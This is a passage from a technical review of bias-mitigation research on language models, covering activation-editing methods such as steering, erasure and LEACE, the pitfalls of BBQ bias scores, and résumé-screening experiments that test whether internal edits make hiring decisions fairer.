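Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reported more encouraging results. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without further bias reduction. For hate speech, the first stage penalised the model whenever its answer depended on the name of a group, such as "Muslim". For other biases, they trained a second classifier to detect dialect or gender from the model's representations, and trained the model to prevent that detection.

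The first three rows of the table show how unevenly a hate speech detector raised false alarms about different groups when tested on 77,000 sentences made from templates. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum. The last row shows the gap in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that don't. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| Final task, with the earlier dataset in brackets | No earlier stage | Earlier stage without mitigation | Earlier stage with mitigation | Mitigation on the final task |
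|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts (other Gab posts) | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Gab posts (Stormfront) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Stormfront (Gab posts) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Pronouns (biographies) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

The effect of mitigation clearly survived the second stage when both stages used the same kind of data. In transfers between Gab and Stormfront, most of the improvement came from training on more hate speech data, and the additional gain from mitigation was within the variation between runs. In the pronoun task, mitigation only partly offset the harm from the earlier stage. Reducing bias directly on the final task worked much better wherever the table allows a comparison, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not match it.

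This evidence comes from one model, as Kaneko and colleagues object, but it covers four datasets on group names and dialect as well as the two on gender that they mention. Jin and colleagues also claimed only that the effect partly survives. The more important difference is that Steed and colleagues weakened general associations between words, while Jin and colleagues, in their work on hate speech, trained the model not to rely on a group's name when making a particular kind of decision. Some of that training remained useful when the next decision was similar.

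### Fairer answers from the same representations

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, removed bias from the fine-tuning data and then measured gender information in the model's internal representations. Their measure, compression, is higher when a second program can extract a person's gender from the representations more easily. To test whether any improvement was superficial, they froze the rest of the model and retrained only its classification layer on the original, biased data.

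For occupation prediction, the table gives bias as a correlation across occupations. The correlation is high if the classifier identifies women's occupations more reliably, relative to men's, in jobs where women are common.

| Change to the biographies | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Drop examples until men and women are equal | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
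| Repeat examples until men and women are equal | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Delete names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the bias, but gender was still nearly as easy to extract from the representations, and retraining the last layer brought most of the bias back. Deleting names and gendered words removed much of the gender information from the representations but hardly changed the bias. The classification layer can evidently leave gender information unused when it is present, or produce the same biased answer in other ways when much of it is gone.

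On the pronoun task, by contrast, adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped cut the accuracy gap from 6.6 points to 2.3 and made gender harder to extract. After retraining, the gap rose only to 3.7. Across all the versions, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in this gap, compared with 5% for the bias measure in the table. Jin and colleagues proposed reusing debiased models for new tasks, but Orgad and colleagues warn developers against doing so without first checking the model's representations.

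### What has changed since

Today, people prompt one model to do many tasks, often without retraining it for any of them. The main explanation for the failures that Kaneko and colleagues reported was that models relearned bias from task data, which can't happen if the weights stay fixed.

Another difference is that in a prompted model, the layers that turn an edited activation into a "Yes" or a "No" were trained before the edit and can't adapt to it. Steed and colleagues erased a direction and then trained a classifier, which could use any traces of gender that remained. Both differences are reasons to expect internal edits to affect decisions more now than they did in the older experiments. Neither applies if an employer fine-tunes the edited model on past hiring decisions, which would recreate the conditions of those experiments.

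Gonen and Goldberg's warning still applies to current models, because they also learn from text in which gender correlates with hobbies, jobs and phrasing. An edit that stops a model from inferring gender from the name on a résumé may still let it infer gender from a mention of a softball team.

Unlike a matched-pair hiring test, the older occupation studies also did not isolate the effect of gender. They compared biographies of male and female surgeons, who may differ in experience or speciality as well as gender.

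## How are a language model's activations edited, and what happens on bias benchmarks?

The effect of an edit depends as much on the texts used to find its direction as on the rule for changing activations along that direction. Comparing texts about men with texts about women gives a direction for gender, while comparing stereotyped and unstereotyped answers to the same questions gives a direction for bias, or at least for whatever else distinguishes the two sets of answers.

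### Steering, erasure and the affine edit

Let $\vec r_+$ and $\vec r_-$ be the average activations for two groups at one layer. The direction is the difference between them, divided by its own length so that it has length 1:

$$\vec u = \frac{\vec r_+ - \vec r_-}{\lVert \vec r_+ - \vec r_- \rVert}$$

The component of an activation $\vec v$ along this direction is the dot product $\vec v \cdot \vec u$. Three common edits change only that component:

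$$\text{steering: } \vec v' = \vec v + \lambda \vec u$$

$$\text{erasure: } \vec v' = \vec v - (\vec v \cdot \vec u)\,\vec u$$

$$\text{affine edit: } \vec v' = \vec v - (\vec v \cdot \vec u - b)\,\vec u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\vec r_+ \cdot \vec u + \vec r_- \cdot \vec u)$$

The researcher chooses λ, the steering strength, and b is the midpoint between the groups. For example, an activation might have a component of 3.0, with the group averages at 2.0 and −1.0.

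| Edit | This activation | First group's average | Second group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Steering by −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so the groups stay 3.0 apart. This makes it a poor way to remove gender information from a model's activations, and researchers who steer against bias tend to use a direction for stereotyped answers rather than one for gender.

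Erasure and the affine edit both close the gap by giving every activation the same component, and they differ only in its value. Erasure uses zero, which has no special meaning here and is closer to the second group's average than to the first's. In some models, the components for ordinary text may be far from zero. If the averages were 502 and 499, erasure would move every activation by about 500 to remove a difference of 3, and later layers would receive values unlike any they received in training. This may be why erasure damaged Gemma-3 so badly, since Karvonen and Marks observed that its activations are exceptionally large.

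Researchers applied the affine edit to race and gender at every token and in every layer, which greatly reduced bias in their hiring task. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The largest drop was in the smaller of two Gemma-3 models.

### What rescaling can leave behind

Before setting the direction's length to 1, Karvonen and Marks also divided each coordinate of the difference between the group averages by that coordinate's standard deviation. This gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot, and it helped preserve Gemma-3's MMLU scores. But the edit no longer removes the whole difference between the averages.

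Suppose the two groups' averages differ by (3, 1) and the coordinates have spreads of 3 and 1. Dividing each difference by its spread gives the new direction, (1, 1). The original difference has a component of (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83, along that direction. Removing that component, the vector (2, 2), leaves (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). The groups' averages now match along the edited direction, but a later layer could still separate the groups on average by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Without the rescaling, the edit would have removed the whole difference, (3, 1).

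The amount of gender information left in a real model after this edit depends on how unequal the spreads are across thousands of coordinates. The model may still have some of this information even if the edit makes its decisions fairer.

### Erasing gender again and again

Even an edit that removes the whole difference between "he" and "she" can miss gender information elsewhere. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed to search for it with linear classifiers, which predict a group from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Their method is Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the repeated training and erasing that Meade and colleagues later tested. If $\vec w_i$ is the direction given by the classifier's weights in round i, with length 1, then n rounds amount to multiplying each activation by

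$$P = (I - \vec w_n \vec w_n^{\top}) \cdots (I - \vec w_1 \vec w_1^{\top})$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and each bracket erases one direction.

On fixed word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning words from female-leaning ones from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten taken from pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%.

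However, a small neural network, which can combine the coordinates in more complicated ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds. WEAT no longer showed a significant association between gendered names and careers, maths or science, but much of the pattern that Gonen and Goldberg had described remained. A job's original gender leaning still correlated at 0.73 with that of its neighbouring words, compared with 0.85 before the edit.

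Most of INLP's rounds may have been unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single erasure along the difference between group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did. INLP still produced better WEAT scores, but following the single erasure with erasures of random directions gave similar results. Part of INLP's advantage on WEAT therefore seems to have had nothing to do with gender.

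### LEACE and the limits of its guarantee

Linear erasure is complete when no linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same score. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if the groups have identical average activations.

One half of the proof shows that when two groups have the same average activation, the best linear predictor ignores the activation. A linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so both groups receive the same average score, whatever the weights. The theorem measures error with convex losses, such as squared error, and under these losses, varying the scores around a fixed average never reduces the expected error.

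Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For two groups whose averages differ by $\vec\delta$, it reduces to

$$\vec x' = \vec x - \frac{\vec\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\vec x - \vec\mu)}{\vec\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\vec\delta}\;\vec\delta$$

Here $\vec\mu$ is the overall average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Each activation moves along $\vec\delta$, and the fraction determines how far. LEACE rescales the coordinates only to compute the fraction, so in the earlier example it would move activations along (3, 1) itself and leave no difference between the averages.

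The guarantee is exact, but it covers only averages. Suppose that after the edit one component is always 0 for women, while for men it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, but only men have positive values. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank members of one group above the other when their averages are equal. A language model's layers also contain non-linear steps. In this example, a step that replaced negative numbers with 0 would raise the men's average to 0.75 and leave the women's at 0, undoing the erasure. For this reason, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, fitting each edit after making the earlier ones.

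The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages, or for new data with the same averages, so it may not hold for résumés that differ from that data. And it applies to the dataset as a whole, so gender may still be recoverable among nurses alone, a problem Ravfogel and colleagues had warned about for linear erasure in general. For example, women's activations might average 1 and men's −1 among nurses, and the reverse among surgeons. If each job has as many men as women and the two jobs are the same size, both genders average 0 overall. LEACE would then change nothing, but an employer recruiting only nurses would be using activations in which gender is easy to detect. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes imposing the constraint separately within each category of the task.

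Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on predicting occupations from biographies. They measured bias as the typical gap, within an occupation, between how often a classifier correctly identified that occupation for men and for women. With BERT representations, erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. The theorem allows this because its guarantee doesn't apply within occupations, where the gap is measured.

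In another experiment, they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, and the error stayed at 0.69, so the damage came from losing grammatical information rather than from the disturbance alone. The same control would help in bias experiments, where a score can improve simply because an edit disturbs the model.

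### Features from a sparse autoencoder

These methods all need texts that someone has sorted into groups. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without such labels. It is a small neural network that learns to describe each activation with a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to rebuild the activation from that list. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard equations:

$$\vec f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\vec x + \vec b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\vec x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\vec f + \vec b_{\text{dec}}$$

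ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each number in $\vec f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Steering with a feature means adding a multiple of its column to the activation.

Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it. Those texts show when the feature is active, but not necessarily what happens when someone increases its activation. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) warns that a feature that responds to a demographic group may not be involved in stereotyped behaviour.

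### How BBQ scores an edited model

Many steering studies measure bias with BBQ. Besides its ambiguous questions, where the right response is that the answer can't be determined, BBQ has a second version of each question in which the passage gives the answer. The bias score for ambiguous questions is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

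where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name someone instead of saying "can't be determined", and $n_{\text{stereotyped}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype.

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions. It correctly says "can't be determined" 40 times, and gives 45 answers that follow the stereotype and 15 that go against it. The bracketed term is 2 × 45/60 − 1 = 0.5, and multiplying it by the share of wrong answers, 0.6, gives a score of 0.30. After an edit, the model says "can't be determined" 80 times, and gives 15 answers that follow the stereotype and 5 that go against it. The score falls to 0.10, even though three quarters of the answers that name someone still follow the stereotype.

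The edited model is better at these questions because it makes fewer unsupported guesses. But an edit could achieve the same score by making the model less likely to answer any question, even when the answer is in the passage. The benchmark also accepts "can't be determined" as an answer, while an employer who demands a yes or a no does not.

### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early test of whether steering features can reduce bias. The researchers chose 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, with labels such as "gender bias awareness" and "multiple perspectives and balance". They added each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and tested the steered model on BBQ, on political questions, and on two exams, one on general knowledge and one on medical knowledge. For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to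 exam scores, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

The best results came from features unrelated to any particular group. Turning the "multiple perspectives" feature up to 5 reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, although the overall BBQ bias score fell by only about 3%. A "neutrality and impartiality" feature lowered bias in all nine of BBQ's categories, but slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

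The feature for awareness of gender bias had the opposite effect. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't especially active in texts about age. Gender bias may have increased because steering made gender more prominent in the model's answers. In an example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence that begins "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it wrote that "she answered politely" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated profession. At 12, it started discussing primary school teachers.

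The appendix also compares steering with prompting, using questions about abortion and immigration rather than BBQ. Across five instructions expressing different views on abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.5%. Prompts too therefore had effects outside their subject. Anthropic concluded that the two methods had broadly comparable effects, and that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. All the bias tests used multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

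### Steering vectors trained on BBQ

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) took their steering directions from BBQ itself. They used Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model from 2023. For each of eight kinds of bias, they made 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question, but one gave the letter of a more stereotyped answer and the other gave the letter of a less stereotyped one. They used the direction that best summarised the differences between the paired activations, and chose the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of BBQ questions.

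They compared steering against instructing the model to give fair and unbiased answers, and against fine-tuning it on the same BBQ data. The table shows averages across the kinds of bias in each test, and higher numbers are always better. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to provoke stereotyped answers, and the StereoSet score combines bias with language ability.

| Test | No change | Instruction | Fine-tuning | Steering |
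|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy (%) | 52.1 | 61.1 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, answers without a stereotype (%) | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet, combined score | 70.6 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 50.7 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

Steering improved scores by 12.8 points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and only 1 on StereoSet. The gain shrank as the test became less like the training data. CLEAR-Bias includes multiple-choice questions much like BBQ's, while StereoSet compares the probabilities of whole sentences. A direction for stereotyping in general should have raised the StereoSet score more, so this one may partly encode how to choose the right option, often "can't answer", in a BBQ question.

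For religion on BBQ, the fairness instruction reached 65.7% and steering 58.0%, contrary to the abstract's claim that steering beat prompting in every case. Steering also lowered the StereoSet score for religion, from 87.6 to 83.5. Its advantage elsewhere may depend partly on the model. The fairness instruction lowered Mistral's score by 16 points on an exam mostly unrelated to fairness, so extra text seems to disrupt this model easily.

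Siddique and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each kind of bias, without separating ambiguous questions from the rest, so their figures can't show how much of the gain came from the model saying "can't answer" more often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) is about this kind of problem, which it calls an answerability confound. An edit can avoid the problem, at least on BBQ. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports the two kinds of question separately and finds that two versions of its debiasing method reduced bias on ambiguous questions with little loss of accuracy on the others.

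### What else changes?

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, measured side effects systematically. They applied five editing methods to three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 17 datasets covering matters such as false statements, flattery, moral judgement and reasoning. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is the typical size of the change in scores that the edit was not meant to affect:

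$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i^{\text{steered}} - y_i\right)^2}$$

If an edit changes one of four such scores by 8 points and leaves the other three unchanged, its entanglement is √(64/4), or 4 points. An improvement raises entanglement as much as a loss of the same size.

The edits for bias helped modestly, with effectiveness below 20% even when they worked. Siu and colleagues suggest that the models may have had little bias left to remove, or that current methods can't make such subtle changes. The edits also changed how often two of the models made false statements, in unpredictable directions. In one setting, an edit that improved Qwen's answers on BBQ could also make the model worse at rejecting toxic statements about social groups, which testing on BBQ alone would not have shown.

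Erasing the difference between group averages gave more benefit per unit of side effects than the affine edit in all three models. This seems to conflict with Karvonen and Marks's experience, but the comparison is imperfect because the erasure acted at every layer, the affine edit acted at only one, and none of the three models was a Gemma-3. A standard form of steering did worst and slightly increased bias in two of the models.

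Overlap between directions is one likely cause of side effects. If the directions for gender bias and age bias have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving activations 5 units along the first also moves them 3 units along the second. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that behaviours share parts of the activation space, so an edit aimed at one category affects others. This could explain why increasing a gender feature raised Claude's age bias.

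Fine-tuning may make steering less precise. Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* that steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype in fine-tuned models. They suspect that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more.

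An overall score can hide this. Suppose that out of 100 answers, a model gives 50 that fit a stereotype, 30 that go against it and 20 that are irrelevant. If an edit changes 15 of the irrelevant answers into ones that go against the stereotype, the stereotyped share of the relevant answers drops from 62.5% to 52.6%, even though the model still gives 50 stereotyped answers. Almost every model people use has had some fine-tuning, so the result for fine-tuned models matters more in practice than the one for pretrained models, though it comes from a small workshop study.

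Researchers have started to treat bias as a possible side effect of other edits. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) steers models towards 500 concepts and checks whether each edit changes BBQ bias, fluency, relevance or exam performance. It uses only 20 BBQ questions per concept and ignores the direction of the bias, which makes small scores hard to interpret. A model that named a person in ten answers, choosing between two people by coin toss each time, would have an average bias score of about 0.25 before the adjustment for accuracy, because ten tosses rarely split evenly.

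Steering has also reduced bias against dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models that receive text in African American English continue it in that dialect or switch to Standard American English. In all six models, steering beat both fine-tuning and a change to how the model selects words on every measure of bias, with no sign of damage to unrelated abilities. But the measure based on the probabilities of the two continuations fell by only 7% to 21%, and the steered models still matched the dialect only 50% to 66% of the time.

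## Do internal interventions change decisions about people?

Karvonen and Marks almost closed the gap between Black and White candidates in résumé screening by editing the activations of four open-weight models: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3, and Mistral Small 24B. They measured the models' decisions rather than their scores on a bias benchmark, so the result shows that an internal edit can change behaviour, but not that an edit which improves a benchmark score will do so.

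### A bias that simple tests missed

Most of the tests used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. Each résumé appeared under names that signal a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man, and the model had to say whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest explained the principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs. The other two warned of legal consequences and told the model to check for hidden assumptions.

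With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was below 2 percentage points in every open model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which reuses some of these résumés to study an expertise direction, also found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include. One prompt named Meta as the employer, listed the job's locations and included the description of company culture from Meta's careers page. Another used General Motors' page and told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Both prompts still contained the instructions against bias, but gaps appeared that favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

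The table gives the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers favour Black candidates, and each arrow goes from the original model's gap to the edited model's. In the last column, the résumés signalled race through the candidate's college instead of their name.

| Model | Simple prompt, no edit | Meta | General Motors, top 10% only | Meta, college only |
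|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |

Commercial models behaved similarly. When the prompt included the Meta details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 7 to 9 points. The gap mostly disappeared when the models had to write a short explanation before answering, but it returned when the prompt also required high selectivity.

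Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. One candidate had spent about 20 years in military IT. Claude judged the experience worth an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing the military background and a dated format.

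The cause of the gaps remains unclear. The language about diversity from Meta's careers page was an obvious possible cause, but deleting it from the prompt left gaps of a similar size in the commercial models, and a prompt about a job at Palantir in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

All four open models would have passed a benchmark built like the simple prompt. An edit would have had almost no room to improve their scores on it, even though the same edit had a large effect with a more realistic prompt. Karvonen and Marks looked for early signs of bias inside the models by checking whether features for race and gender already influenced answers to simple prompts. These features seemed more common in models that later showed more bias, but Karvonen and Marks drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

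### What the edit changed

After the affine edit, the largest gap averaged over the four instructions was 2.4 points in favor of women, in Mistral with the Meta details, down from 6.8 points. The edit lowered the models' scores on the MMLU exam by up to 3.7 points.

Directions from machine-written scenarios therefore also worked on real résumés. The college test is stronger evidence, because there is little reason for a direction based on names to capture a college's prestige. The edit also shrank the gaps between colleges, so it probably acts on something close to race itself.

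An employer uses one prompt, not the average of four, and the gaps for individual prompts are sometimes larger than the averages. When the prompt told Gemma-3 12B to check for hidden assumptions, the model favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it. With the longest instruction, it favoured women by 0.5 points before the edit and men by 3.2 points after it. Each figure comes from about 220 pairs, so a single decision moves the gap by almost half a point, and some of the variation is surely noise.

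The data also can't show that the bias has gone. If changing the name still flips the decision in one pair in ten, then 888 pairs (222 for each of four instructions) give a 90% interval of about 1.7 points either side of the measured gap. A measured gap of 0.5 points would have an interval from −1.2 to 2.2, which would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 2.5 points but not one with a margin of 1 point. The true interval is probably wider, because the same résumés appear under all four instructions. For the edited models, Karvonen and Marks report interview rates but not how often changing the name flips a decision, so names could still be changing decisions in both directions.

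The edit also changed how many candidates got an interview. With the Meta details, Mistral accepted 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates before the edit, and 33% of each after it. The gap closed because Mistral rejected more Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it.

Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, but not Gemma-3 12B, where both groups did better after the edit than either had before. The edit seems to have made that model generally more lenient. In the General Motors test, where the prompt asked for roughly the top 10%, Gemma-3 12B accepted 59% of candidates before the edit and 74% after it. With the simple prompt, no model's acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points, so a check on simple prompts would also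 have missed this side effect.

These results concern a single yes-or-no decision in one occupation. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, leaving out age, disability and every other ethnic group. The prompts contained no detailed job description, and the models never ranked applicants, as they might in a full hiring process.

### A race subspace that did not transfer well

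An earlier study had reduced racial bias with a different kind of edit, but the edit was much less successful when the prompt changed. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applicants for university places and jobs. Each university applicant had a name, a grade average, and a number of clubs and strong recommendation letters. The model answered "Yes" or "No" to each applicant.

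Every profile appeared under an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile contributes 0 if all four decisions are the same, 43.3 if one differs from the other three, and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's score for admissions was 13.5, so the decision changed with the name for between 27% and 31% of profiles. Changes that favor different groups in different profiles can cancel out in a gap in acceptance rates, but they all add to this score.

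Instructions against discrimination made Gemma's hiring decisions worse. Telling it not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score from 8.6 to 20.3. Most of the other instructions made it reject every applicant, which gives a perfect bias score of 0.

Nguyen and Tan looked for race with a method called distributed alignment search. It trains a subspace, or set of directions, so that swapping the contents of the subspace has the same effect as swapping the names. Suppose one applicant is called Lakesha and another Connor, and their qualifications differ. The method runs both prompts and replaces part of Lakesha's activation with the matching part of Connor's:

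$$\vec h' = P_{\perp}\,\vec h_{\text{Lakesha}} + P\,\vec h_{\text{Connor}}$$

Here $P$ keeps only what lies inside the subspace, and $P_{\perp}$ only what lies outside it. The model should give the answer it would give if Lakesha's qualifications appeared under Connor's name. Training adjusts the subspace to make this happen as often as possible. For Gemma, the best results came from a subspace of 500 dimensions, out of 2,048, at the last token of the prompt. Swapping its contents produced the intended answer up to 85% of the time.

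To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's component in this subspace with the average over a batch of applicants. Gemma's bias score fell by 57% for admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and by 38% for hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3). In admissions, the acceptance rate for Black applicants rose from 50%, the lowest of any group, to 63%, the highest, while the rate for White applicants fell from 62% to 58%. In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias by 32% for admissions but didn't work for hiring.

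Erasing the subspace was riskier than averaging it. Erasure lowered the admissions score further, to 2.6, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Erasing 500 random dimensions instead had the same result in both tasks, so an edit of this size can break the model whichever dimensions it removes.

The subspace found for admissions also worked for hiring, where it lowered Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. It failed when the same facts about university applicants appeared as a bulleted list instead of sentences. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but mostly because the model rejected nearly everyone, with the acceptance rate falling from 41% to 4%.

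In a third version, the prompt stated each applicant's race. The unedited Gemma accepted 71% of Latino applicants and 19% of White ones, although it had favoured White applicants when names were the only signal of race. Averaging the subspace lowered the bias score from 22.3 to 4.8. Replacing the whole activation with an average lowered it to 5.1, so targeting the subspace added little.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and derived their directions from unrelated text partly to test whether their edit would transfer. The two methods differ in several ways that could explain the better result.

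| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction or subspace | Difference between two groups' average activations | Training to reproduce the effect of changing a name |
| Size | One direction for race and one for gender | 500 dimensions for race |
| Place of the edit | Every token and every layer | Last token, one layer |
| New value | Fixed midpoint between the groups | Average over a batch of applicants |
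| Size of models | 12 to 27 billion weights | 2 to 3 billion weights |

Training 500 dimensions on one prompt's decisions makes it easy to fit peculiarities of that prompt, such as its layout. Taking the difference between averages over many scenarios doesn't use the decisions, and it tends to cancel out the peculiarities of any one scenario. The location of the edit may also matter, because the last token's activation is used to produce the "Yes" or "No", so an error there can easily push every answer the same way. Larger models may also represent race more consistently. The studies share no model or task, so these explanations can't be separated.

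### Retraining a model to even out stereotypes

Neither study shows whether a better benchmark score leads to fairer decisions. Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested this by measuring both in the same models. They edited the weights of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Phi-3 Mini by retraining the models on questions about money and work. One question asks who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers.

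The bias score is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, after scaling the probabilities to sum to 1. On average, Llama gave the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.78 and the other answer 0.22, for a score of 0.56. A score of 0 means the model has no preference.

The retraining pursues four aims at once, with a weight for each:

- to make the stereotyped answer less probable
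- to make the opposite answer more probable
- to shrink the squared difference between the two probabilities
- to keep the model's predictions on neutral questions close to those of the original model.

The third aim distinguishes the method, which Arzaghi and colleagues call Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning. Without this aim, Gemma and Phi switched to the opposite stereotype, giving almost all the probability to the answer that had been less likely.

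The retrained models had much lower gaps on new questions of the same kind, and somewhat lower gaps on two familiar benchmarks.

| Test | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about money and work | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.418 → 0.029 |
| BBQ, gender | 0.360 → 0.225 | 0.621 → 0.328 | 0.519 → 0.469 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 0.616 → 0.427 | 0.654 → 0.488 | 0.631 → 0.600 |

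They then gave the models three prediction tasks based on records of real people. The tasks were to predict whether each of 1,000 people was a good credit risk (German Credit), whether people in Utah had a job (ACS Employment), and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (Adult). A program turned each record into a short text. In one set of tests, the researchers fine-tuned the language model to make the prediction. In another, they left it unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its activations.

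One of their measures of unfairness is called equalised odds. For Adult, it takes the people who really do earn more than $50,000 and finds how much the rate of "yes" predictions differs between men and women. It then does the same for people who earn less, and adds the two differences. Lower is fairer. These are the results for the fine-tuned models:

| Task | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Phi-3 Mini |
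|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Employment | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.318 → 0.288 |
| Adult | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.399 → 0.362 |
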